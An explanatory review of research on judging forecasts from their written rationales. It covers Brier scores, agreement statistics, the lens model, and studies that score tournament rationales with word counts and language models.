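# Judging reasoning from its written rationale alone

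## The question and the measures used to answer it

A rationale is the written reasons someone gives for a forecast, an answer, a proof or a recommendation. Analysts attach rationales to intelligence estimates, students write them in exams, and language models produce them with many of their answers. Readers often have to decide from the rationale alone how far to trust a conclusion, before anyone knows whether it is right. A grader is a reader, either a person or a language model, who also gives the rationale a mark. Researchers have studied how well these judgments work in forecasting tournaments, essay marking, peer review and the checking of mathematical reasoning.

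Forecasting tournaments offer the simplest cases. Contestants state the probability that an event will happen, many add a rationale, and the organisers score the probabilities once the outcomes are known. In a 2019 tournament, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, compares two of the answers. One forecaster guessed at the North Korean leader's thinking: "When Kim feels ignored he goes to great lengths" to get attention. The other noted that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017.

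Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues would bet on the forecaster who looked at past launches over the one who reasoned from Kim's feelings, and they expect that person to do better on other questions too. A past launch date can be turned into a rough frequency and then a probability. It is much harder to get a number from Kim's feelings, since he has presumably felt ignored on many days without a launch. But they call this a bet for the long run, and a shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude count of past cases. The count here is very crude, because the forecaster gives only one date and doesn't mention how often launches came before it.

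### Three links that can fail

Anyone who trusts a conclusion because of its rationale relies on some mix of three links.

One link runs from the actual reasoning to the text. The forecaster who cited 2017 may have started from a hunch and looked up the date afterwards. Researchers who study language models call this link faithfulness, and people have trouble with it too. In the final year of an earlier IARPA tournament, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had compared the case at hand with a class of similar past cases. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues compared those answers with the results of a program that looked for such comparisons in the rationales, and the two measures correlated at only 0.29. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.) Neither measure records what people actually thought, so we can't tell from the correlation which was wrong.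 But it does show that people's reports of their reasoning can differ considerably from what they wrote at the time.

Another possible link is between a rationale's text and whether its conclusion is true. Rationales that cite past frequencies may accompany more accurate forecasts, or the text may have little to do with accuracy.

The last step is from the text to the reader's mark. The reader may overlook good evidence in the rationale about its own accuracy, or give high marks for length and polish.

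These links are more independent than they look. If people who know the launch record are better forecasters, then mentioning the record is a useful sign of accuracy even when the forecaster added it after choosing a number. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the forecast, but not for one who wants to know how the forecaster thinks or what the same forecaster will do on a very different question.

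Before measuring anything, a study of graders has to state whether their marks are meant to track sound reasoning or correct conclusions, because either can occur without the other. A student can make two algebra mistakes that cancel and still get the right answer, or reason well for a page and miscopy a digit in the last line. In forecasting, some mismatch is unavoidable. Someone who says 90% because an event of that kind has followed nine times out of ten will be on the wrong side of the outcome one time in ten, with no fault in the reasoning.

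### The Brier score, and how little one outcome shows

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

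Lower scores are better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, originally added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so his scale runs to 2, and some researchers still use it. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a 75% forecast for an event that then occurs, which scores 0.125 on Brier's scale and half that, 0.0625, on the scale used here.

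Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His has that property, and a line of algebra in Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, makes it easy to see. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The left-hand term comes from the randomness of the event, so the forecaster cannot control it. The right-hand term is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

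Now take an event whose true chance is 0.8. Forecaster A says 0.8, which is exactly right. Forecaster B says 0.6.

| | Score if the event happens (chance 0.8) | Score if it does not (chance 0.2) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A says 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| B says 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

A is a much better forecaster than B, whose forecast is off by 20 percentage points. But B gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is one time in five. All of A's expected score comes from randomness that no skill could remove.

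Repetition helps, but slowly. Over ten questions of this kind, B still beats A about 12% of the time and ties another 20%. Over a hundred, B's chance of winning drops below 1%. But 20 points is a large error, and it is always in the same direction. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a closer contest, in which the true chances are near 50% and one forecaster is off by 10 points. That forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and it takes 400 questions to bring the chance down to about 2%. Aldous ran simulations in which both contestants make errors. With typical errors of 10 and 15 points, the better one wins a 100-question tournament only about three times in four. When he simulated a tournament of 300 contestants of varied skill, some close to perfect, the winner was most often around the hundredth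 most accurate. That result shouldn't be applied directly to real tournaments, because he assumed that contestants' errors are independent of each other, which he says is unrealistic.

Forecasters do differ in skill, but it takes many outcomes to see the difference. Mellers and colleagues followed 743 people through two years of an IARPA tournament, in which each person attempted 121 questions on average. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. The hundred best and hundred worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament.

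### Why correlations are small for single forecasts

Much of the evidence on rationales consists of correlations between some feature of the text and accuracy, and the noise just described limits how high these correlations can be. The example of A and B shows how low that limit can be. Suppose there are thousands of forecasts on separate events, each event with a true chance of 0.8, and half the forecasts are made A's way and half B's. Even if a reader could always tell from the rationale which forecasts were A's, the correlation between the reader's verdicts and the Brier scores would be only 0.11.

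If each forecaster now answers a hundred such questions, the correlation between the same verdicts and each forecaster's average score rises to 0.75. This is because averaging removes most of the chance variation from the scores, leaving mostly the difference between A and B, and not because the reader has learned anything new.

Real data behave in much the same way. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed rationales from an IARPA tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They distinguish the forecast level, meaning accuracy on one forecast, from the forecaster level, meaning a person's average accuracy over a season. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, which is about the best guide to skill that anyone has, correlated at 0.13 with accuracy on single forecasts and at 0.70 with the season's average. (That these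 are so close to 0.11 and 0.75 is luck, since the invented example could have had other numbers.)

A correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 can be a respectable result at the forecast level, and a correlation of 0.5 at the forecaster level is not evidence that a reader could confidently pick the better of two individual forecasts. It is more useful to compare a correlation with that of another predictor on the same forecasts. Researchers also have to account for question difficulty, because anyone can score well on an easy question. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues do this at the forecast level by comparing each forecast's Brier score with the score of the median of the eleven preceding forecasts.

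### Validity, reliability and kappa

Validity is how closely a mark tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is either the correctness of the conclusion or the soundness of the reasoning. A mark can track one well and the other poorly. Reliability is how consistently different graders, or the same grader on different days, give the same rationale the same mark.

Reliability is much easier to measure than validity, since it needs only a couple of graders and no knowledge of the truth. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Graders who all mark by length will agree almost perfectly, but their marks will predict the truth only as well as length does. Low reliability does limit validity. If two graders' marks correlate at 0.5, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the truth, then neither grader's marks can correlate with the truth at more than about 0.71, the square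 root of 0.5.

When marks come in categories, such as pass and fail, raw agreement flatters the graders, because some of it would arise by chance. Kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula for the best-known version, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of the same 100 rationales. If they chose which ones to pass at random, they would agree on about 82 (81 joint passes and one joint fail). If they actually agree on 88, kappa is $(0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.33, well below the raw agreement of 0.88.

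The weak point is $P_e$, which has to be estimated. Cohen's method estimates it from how often each grader uses each category, as in the example. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that this approach has been criticized and that an alternative by Gwet has become more popular. The choice makes a large difference when most marks fall in one category. Gwet's usual formula gives 0.85 for the same hundred rationales. A kappa reported without the raw agreement and the share of passes can mislead in either direction.

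Researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa for marks on a scale, such as essay scores from 1 to 6. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

### The lens model

Low validity could have several causes. The reader may be relying on the wrong features of the text, or the text may have few useful ones. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is a way to distinguish these causes. It treats a judgment as based on cues, which are observable features imperfectly correlated with the truth. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of forecasting the weather from today's temperature and rainfall. For a rationale, the cues might be its length, whether it cites past frequencies, and how strongly it hedges. One side of the lens is how the cues relate to the truth, and the other is how they relate to the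 judgment.

To put numbers on it, a researcher fits two linear models to the same rationales. One predicts the truth (say, the forecaster's accuracy) from the cues, and the other predicts the reader's mark from those cues. The lens model equation then splits up the reader's success. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, it is

$$r_a = G \, R_e \, R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

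- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the reader's marks and the truth.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high when the reader weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- $R_e$ is predictability, the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues.
- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the reader's actual marks and the marks that the reader's own model predicts. A reader who weights length heavily on Monday and ignores it on Tuesday has a low $R_s$.
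- $C$ is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the reader picks up something real that the list of cues omits, such as a factual error, or combines the cues in some useful non-linear way.

If $C$ is zero, achievement is the product of matching, predictability and consistency, so a low value for any one of them makes achievement low. Suppose the cues in a rationale predict single-forecast accuracy at 0.2. A reader with perfect matching and consistency achieves 0.2, while a reader with 0.8 on both achieves 0.13.

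Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from five decades of studies. Mean achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79, consistency at 0.80 and $C$ at 0.05. So people do fairly well on average, in tasks where the cues are informative. A separate review, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, reports a lower mean achievement of 0.42 across 43 tasks, and 0.22 for the psychology tasks.

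Two results in Karelaia and Hogarth bear on reading prose. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, and a paragraph of argument has many. $C$ was 0.13 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves, as readers of a rationale do, and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. People who search for their own evidence seem to use cues the researcher didn't list, so a study that measures only length and a few word counts may underestimate what a careful reader gets from the text.

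They also estimated that mean achievement would rise from 0.55 to 0.64 if each judge were replaced by their own linear model, which applies the judge's weights the same way every time. This is a point in favour of mechanical graders even when they have no more information than the human, although perfect consistency doesn't correct wrong weights.

The lens model covers two of the three links. Its predictability term describes the link from text to truth, and its matching and consistency terms describe how the reader turns text into a mark. The equation has no term for the link from reasoning to text, so a reader could score well on every term and still be wrong about how the writer reached the conclusion.

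## Features of forecasting rationales that go with accuracy

A rationale can help a reader judge a forecast's accuracy only if features of its text are related to accuracy. The lens model's predictability term measures the strength of this relationship. Tournament archives are useful for estimating it because they hold tens of thousands of rationales for forecasts that the organisers have since scored. Early studies used programs that count words. In a 2026 study, a language model scored each rationale for sixty patterns of reasoning, and these scores predicted accuracy much better than word counts did. But the model's prompt included the forecast as well as the rationale, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the text.

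### Words that good forecasters use

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with written justifications, made by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They ranked the forecasters by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the justifications of the 500 best with those of the 500 worst.

The best forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 tokens (words and punctuation marks) against 47 for less accurate forecasters. They used more numbers and nouns, fewer verbs and less emotional language, and they quoted outside sources more often. They wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. Their prose scored as harder to read on standard readability formulas.

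Zong and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from their text, and these were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used counts of single words and word pairs did about as well as BERT, an early language model. In a more practical test, the classifier had only the first justification that each person wrote. Of the 100 people BERT ranked highest, 67 were in the better half of all forecasters, compared with 62 when people were ranked by the Brier score of the same first forecast. This is a weak comparison because one outcome shows so little about skill, but a text score is available before the outcome.

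It is less clear what the classifiers had learned. The phrases that counted most in a forecaster's favour included "it seems unlikely", "there is no" and "they won't", and those that counted most against included "it will be", "there will be" and "will continue to". Zong and colleagues see signs of uncertainty in the favourable phrases, but most of these also suggest a forecast of "no", and several of the unfavourable ones suggest "yes". If most of the events on the site failed to happen, as might be expected for questions about missile tests and surprise visits, a classifier could do well by favouring people who argued that nothing would happen. Even if those people are better forecasters, the classifier would be inferring their forecasts from the text and learning little about the quality of their reasoning.

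The second half of the study avoids some of these problems. Zong and colleagues took 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share, and compared each analyst's more accurate notes with the same analyst's less accurate ones. They trained their classifiers on notes from 2014 to 2016 and tested them on different companies in 2018. BERT was right 64% to 71% of the time, depending on how extreme the notes' accuracy or inaccuracy was. So the text gave some indication of which of a person's forecasts were more accurate, as well as which people were more accurate.

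On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters made more uncertain statements, but in the analyst dataset, an analyst's more accurate notes contained fewer of them. To explain the difference, Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters may be more cautious in general, while anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. They checked whether the more cautious analysts were also more accurate on average, and found a correlation of -0.24 between uncertain statements and error. This fits their explanation, but it is very weak evidence because there were only 19 analysts.

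### Comparison classes and conflicting arguments

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, the published version of the study with the North Korean missile example, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) started from two ideas about good reasoning. One is that good forecasters use comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases from which they can estimate how often an event occurs. The other is that they show dialectical complexity, which means acknowledging conflicting considerations and trying to reconcile them. Elaborative complexity, by contrast, means giving more reasons for the same side. Roughly, dialectical writers use "however" a lot and elaborative writers use "moreover". Because forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident, the researchers expected dialectical complexity to improve accuracy, but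 not elaborative complexity.

A program for measuring complexity already existed, but Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues had to build one to detect comparison classes. For each of 100 questions, they picked one rationale that used a comparison class and one that didn't. Pairing them by question kept the program from treating words like "gold" as signs of good method just because people often use past prices on questions about gold. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the word counts. The most useful words included "year", "last", "average" and "between". On more than 300 further rationales, the model's output correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's ratings. That is good enough for comparing averages, though the detector must often be wrong about individual rationales.

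They applied these measures to two groups. The first was 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who wrote 27,507 rationales for a 2019 tournament. A person's average comparison-class score correlated with accuracy at 0.18, and their average dialectical complexity at 0.20. The correlations were 0.12 for word count and 0.11 for elaborative complexity. The second group came from the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015. Across 1,948 forecaster-years, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. In both groups, these two measures correlated with accuracy more strongly than word count did, by more than chance would explain.

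Word count is an important alternative explanation, because among the Mechanical Turk forecasters it correlated at more than 0.7 with both cues. A longer rationale has more room to mention a past frequency and to include a "however".

The higher correlations in the Good Judgment data also need some care, because those forecasters worked under very different conditions. In the fourth year, untrained people working alone wrote 28 words per rationale on average and were slightly less accurate than the typical participant. The "superforecasters", whom the organisers had picked for their accuracy in earlier years and put together in teams, wrote 83 words and were much more accurate. Any habit of writing that spreads within superforecaster teams will correlate with accuracy when a researcher pools everyone, whether or not it helps anyone forecast. The Mechanical Turk forecasters had no such teams,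 so their lower figures may be closer to what a reader could expect within an ordinary group. (They also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.)

Hedging was again an unreliable sign of accuracy, and the direction of the relationship has differed between studies. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" correlated with accuracy at 0.17 among the Mechanical Turk forecasters and at 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in the Good Judgment data. Forecasters trained in probability were more accurate but used fewer tentative words.

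Forecasters' tick-box reports of using comparison classes correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.15) than the program's analysis of the same year's rationales did (0.33).

Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, tried to predict whether individual forecasts would prove correct. They had 1,530 predictions with rationales and trained a model on linguistic features, the forecasters' psychological traits and evaluations by peers. They report excellent accuracy on held-out data, and in a simulation they used the model's output to combine predictions into highly accurate forecasts. This is encouraging for filtering forecasts, but it doesn't show how much the text of the rationales contributed. The inputs also included the forecast probabilities and their distance from the group's average, and either could be a good predictor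 without the rationale.

### Sixty patterns and one score

The comparison-class detector required a special training set to detect a single pattern of reasoning. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues used a language model to measure sixty such patterns at once. They call these patterns Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) and drew them from forecasting practice and research on judgment. Each EQM has a name, a plain-English description and a prediction, fixed in advance, about whether it should go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

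The pattern "Statistical Reasoning" covers looking to past occurrences or data, including the use of a comparison class, and was expected to go with accuracy. "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view, was expected to go with inaccuracy. Other patterns cover the use of news sources, agreement with teammates, attention to the time left before a question closes, and "FOG" (fact-deficient, obfuscating generalities).

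GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored every pattern in every rationale as 0 (no evidence of it), 1 (some, but incomplete or mixed) or 2 (clear evidence). It worked only from descriptions of the patterns, without worked examples or keyword lists, and scored all sixty at once. The scoring cost about $400 in total.

The rationales came from the same Good Judgment Project archive that the 2022 study used. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues kept only the first rationale that each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, and dropped any under ten words. The length rule removed a lot of empty text, since "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears over 37,000 times in the archive. These rules left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions. Half of them were 35 words or shorter, so most of this evidence is about a few sentences rather than a developed argument. The model detected causal reasoning in 77% of the rationales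 and statistical reasoning in 19%.

To turn the pattern scores into one number, they used LASSO regression. Ordinary regression looks for weights that make the predictions as close as possible to the observed accuracy. LASSO adds a penalty for the total size of the weights:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |\beta_j|$$

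Here $y_i$ is the accuracy of forecast $i$, $x_{ij}$ is its score on pattern $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that pattern. A larger $\lambda$ sets more weights to exactly zero, which helps avoid giving weight to patterns that fit the data by luck. A rationale's composite score is the accuracy that the fitted model predicts for its forecast.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues divided the questions into five sets and scored the rationales in each set with weights fitted on the other four, so a question's outcome never affected the composite scores of its own rationales. For comparison, they ran word count and 122 older text measures through the same procedure, including the comparison-class detector and the complexity program from the 2022 study.

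They measured accuracy in two ways. For each forecast, they subtracted its Brier score from that of the crowd median at the time. If the crowd says 10%, the forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster beats the crowd by about 0.01. If it does happen, the forecaster loses by 0.15. For each forecaster, they scored the person's latest forecast on every day a question was open, compared the average with other people's on the same question, and averaged the results over the season's questions. They included only people who had written rationales on at least ten questions, which left 1,770 forecaster-seasons. The season measure rewards people who keep their forecasts up to date, even though the rationales all come from their first attempts.

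### What the score predicts

The composite of EQMs correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts, compared with 0.06 for the older measures. At the forecaster level, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues preregistered both comparisons, but nearly everything else in the paper is exploratory.

If scores and accuracy followed a joint normal distribution (they don't quite, so this is rough), a correlation of 0.19 would mean that the higher-scoring of two forecasts is the more accurate one about 56% of the time. For the older measures, the figure would be 52%. Comparing two forecasters over their whole seasons would give figures of about 67% and 63%.

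The patterns with the largest weights were these:

| | Goes with better accuracy | Goes with worse accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single forecasts | Forecast and rationale align (0.023); inevitable or impossible (0.011) | Extreme confidence (-0.019); confirmation bias (-0.010) |
| Season averages | Forecast and rationale align (0.046); timing (0.032); agreeing with a teammate (0.025) | Simplification bias (-0.036); forecast and rationale misalign (-0.031); inside view (-0.027) |

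The inside view means analysing only the case at hand, without reference to precedent. Its weight supports the older work on comparison classes. But Statistical Reasoning, the pattern closest to what the 2022 study measured, got a weight of only 0.001 at either level, so citing a base rate adds almost nothing to a rationale's score once the other patterns are in the model. Past frequencies may still be useful, because LASSO tends to spread or drop weight among overlapping patterns, and no analytical pattern correlated negatively with accuracy on its own.

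The patterns "extreme confidence" and "inevitable or impossible" have opposite weights, though they sound nearly the same. The first applies to forecasters who are nearly certain of their forecast, and the second to those who call the outcome inevitable or impossible. The second may separate people who had found a real obstacle, such as a legal deadline, from people who were merely sure of themselves. The analysis doesn't settle this, and weights on overlapping patterns are hard to interpret separately.

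When the patterns were tested individually, 23 correlated significantly with accuracy at the forecast level under a strict test, 21 of them in the predicted direction. At the forecaster level, 36 passed the test, 34 of them in the predicted direction. One of the exceptions was "wallowing in uncertainty", or lamenting that a situation is too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better accuracy.

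Better forecasters tended to write longer rationales, but the length of a single rationale was almost useless for judging that forecast's accuracy. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.24 with a forecaster's average accuracy over the season, but at less than 0.01 with the accuracy of a single forecast.

The link between agreeing with a teammate and accuracy may reflect whether people were on a team, and which one, more than how they reasoned. Only people in teams could agree with a teammate, and teams, especially those made up of superforecasters, were more accurate to begin with.

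The choice of model made little difference to the overall result. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, did the scoring, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.54. Small changes to the prompt also left most individual scores unchanged, but when GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request, on a sample of 500 rationales, it gave the same score as before only 60% of the time. When it was asked only about mismatches between forecast and rationale, it found clear evidence of one in 497 of the 500. The meaning of a score of 2 evidently depends on the list of patterns in the prompt, so anyone who borrows a few EQMs for another purpose would need to validate them again.

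### Weak rationales are easier to spot than excellent ones

A correlation may not show where in its range a score is useful. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score and averaged each group's accuracy. The lowest group was less accurate than the crowd median by 0.13, and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. So a low score is a reason for suspicion, but a very high score is hardly better than a fairly high one.

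Some of this comes from the accuracy measure. Suppose the crowd median is exactly right that an event has a 10% chance. A forecaster can at best expect to tie with the crowd, by also saying 10%. Someone who says 20% loses by 0.01 on average, and someone who says 90% loses by 0.64. Forecasters can do much worse than a good crowd but only slightly better, so any valid score will look most useful for identifying the worst forecasters.

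That is only part of the explanation. In a later dataset, the researchers measured accuracy by rank among people who answered the same question, which leaves as much room at the top as at the bottom. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy still rose by 0.07 across the lowest three groups, but by only 0.01 across the middle three and 0.01 across the top three. Season averages showed the same pattern less sharply, and in the original data they improved somewhat all the way up the range.

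### Against a track record

People deciding which forecasts to believe may have information besides the text. To compare EQMs with that information, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next, using 990 forecaster-seasons with enough data in both. The table gives average correlations with accuracy over the three pairs of seasons, without their signs. Update size is how far a person typically moves a forecast when revising it, and smaller updates go with better accuracy.

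| Predictor | Single forecasts | Season averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average update size | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| EQM composite | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Composite of older text measures | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The EQM score predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's record over a whole season did. This is plausible because a track record is the same for every forecast a person makes, while the score can differ between a careful forecast and a careless one by the same person. Unlike the other two leading predictors, the score doesn't require earlier outcomes or later revisions.

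Past accuracy was clearly the best predictor of a person's accuracy over a season, and the EQM composite did about as well as update size. Some of the composite's 0.55 correlation may reflect how active people were rather than what they wrote, because for this comparison the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered and gave the EQM model the number of questions as an extra predictor.

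The researchers also tested whether the scores could improve a crowd forecast. For each question, they ranked the first thirty forecasts by one of the predictors and combined only the top twenty or top ten. Ranking people by past accuracy or by their season-average EQM score gave the clearest improvements over using all thirty. Ranking by the EQM score of the individual forecast did little, especially when they took the median, because the score mostly identifies bad forecasts and a median already limits their effect.

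The season-average score would be harder to use in practice than this test suggests, because it draws on rationales from the whole season, including some written after the forecast in question. Using it would mean waiting for those later rationales, though not for outcomes.

### Questions that the model could not remember

The tournament questions closed between 2011 and 2015, and GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so that data may well have included the outcomes of many questions. This could have made the model more likely to find "extreme confidence" or "simplification bias" in rationales for forecasts that turned out wrong, even without instructions to do so.

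To deal with this, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues applied the old weights, without refitting them, to a separate forecasting experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. It supplied 42,809 rationales on 24 questions. Instead of giving one probability, forecasters gave a median and a range for some quantity, and the researchers ranked the forecasts on each question by their error. The EQM composite correlated at 0.16 with accuracy on single forecasts and at 0.46 with the averages of 2,221 forecasters. (Human ratings of helpfulness did slightly better than EQMs on single forecasts here, and worse on forecasters.)

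This is strong evidence against memory as the main explanation. It also eases the worry about teams, because these people wrote their rationales before they had contact with teammates. They were also new people, whereas in the earlier tests the same person could appear in both the fitting and testing data.

The accuracy measures differ, so the drop from 0.19 to 0.16 is not an exact measure of how much the method lost. More importantly, the test has only 24 questions, and therefore only 24 sets of outcomes, however many people answer them. If most of the quantities came in lower than people expected, any style of writing that goes with low forecasts would look like a sign of skill. Repeating the test on a few hundred new questions would be more convincing than repeating it with more forecasters.

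### Teaching people to write better rationales

These results are all correlations. A reader can use the patterns as signs of accuracy, but the results don't show that someone who adopts the patterns will forecast better. Good forecasters may look up past frequencies because they are careful, and the care itself may make them accurate.

The tournament's organisers assigned some forecasters at random to training in probability, which covered comparison classes, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. In an appendix, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compare 214 newcomers who received the training with 199 who didn't. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29. After adjustment for length, their rationales scored higher on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and "Fact Based". These patterns are close to what the course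 taught, which is good evidence that the scores reflect real changes in what people write.

Accuracy, however, was almost identical in the two groups, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. In the first of the three seasons, the trained group was more accurate by 0.34 standard deviations, but that could easily be chance, and the later seasons showed little difference. So people learned to write more like good forecasters, but this comparison gives no sign that their forecasts became more accurate.

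The data can't rule out that training modestly improves accuracy as well as changing the prose, because the margin of error with groups of this size is about 0.2 standard deviations either way. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, who used a much larger part of the same archive, did find that training was associated with better accuracy.

Four of the five patterns that rose with training have no weight in the composite at either level, and the fifth, Statistical Reasoning, has almost none. The training had no clear effect on the patterns that matter most to the score, which are matching the forecast to the argument and avoiding extreme confidence or oversimplification. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether teaching these habits would improve accuracy. It does show that some of the most recognisable marks of good method are easy to teach, and that a reader who gave those marks a lot of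 weight would have rated the trained newcomers above equally accurate untrained ones.

### The model also had the forecast

The sample prompt in the paper's appendix gives the model both the forecast and the rationale, along with the question, the rules for resolving it and the date. In that example, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, and wrote that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

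"Forecast and rationale align", the pattern with the largest weight at both levels, compares the forecast number with the text, so it can't be judged without the number. Judging extreme confidence doesn't strictly need the number, but a model given 99% next to a mild paragraph will probably be influenced by it. The number alone could also explain much of the link between confidence and accuracy. A wrong forecast close to 0% or 100% can score far worse than a wrong one near the middle, and a forecast of 90% for something that rarely happens will usually score badly whatever reasons come with it.

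The comparison with the older text measures is weaker because those programs had only the text of the rationale, while GPT-4o was also given the question and the forecast. Some of the gap between 0.06 and 0.19 may come from a better reading of the text, and some from the extra information. None of the paper's benchmarks uses the forecast probability alone, so there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

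The appendices don't settle the question either. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tried six variations of the prompt, shuffling the patterns, changing the format of the scores or dropping the request for a one-sentence summary. Every version, including the one that scored one pattern at a time, kept the forecast in the prompt. The checks compare the new scores only with the original ones, not with outcomes. In the 2025 data, the pattern definitions themselves refer to the forecaster's median and range.

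The text of a rationale seems to carry some information about accuracy beyond the forecast itself. Patterns that don't refer to the forecast, such as concrete reasoning and reliance on verifiable facts, correlated with accuracy in the expected direction. The older measures, which had no access to the probability, reached 0.39 at the forecaster level, and Zong and colleagues got useful predictions from words alone. At the forecast level, the text-only figures from this archive are low, at 0.06 for the older measures and 0.07 for human ratings of a subset of the rationales. A language model that read only the rationale might do better, but it is unknown how close it would come to 0.19.

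The distinction matters a good deal for the claim that the quality of written reasoning predicts accuracy, and for any comparison with human raters of these rationales, who saw only the text. It doesn't matter to a manager who receives a forecast with its reasons, since he can read both and sensibly take into account whether they fit together. The missing test is simply to score the same rationales again with the forecast removed, and compare the result with a model that has only the probability and its distance from the crowd median. The original scoring cost about $400, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

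## What human readers reward in forecasting rationales

In the last season of the ACE tournament, the IARPA contest that produced most of the data in the previous section, forecasters rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5. The ratings barely predicted whether a particular forecast was accurate, although a person's average rating predicted fairly well how accurate that person was over the season. Readers strongly favored longer rationales, but length had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts. In a later experiment, however, readers' ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than a language model's scores did, so the ACE results don't show that people in general can't judge a forecast from its rationale.

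### How the readers rated

The tournament's organisers ran two forecasting platforms that season. They took rationales from one and showed them as "tips" to forecasters on the other, who had already forecast the same questions. Readers didn't see who had written a tip or what probability the writer had given. After rating a tip, they could revise their forecast.

The scale ran from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful", but its labels also mentioned CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training course. The checklist includes looking for comparison classes, searching for information, identifying the key players and allowing for unlikely events. Readers therefore used one number to rate both how useful they found the tip and how well it applied the checklist. The organisers did not ask readers how accurate they thought the forecast was.

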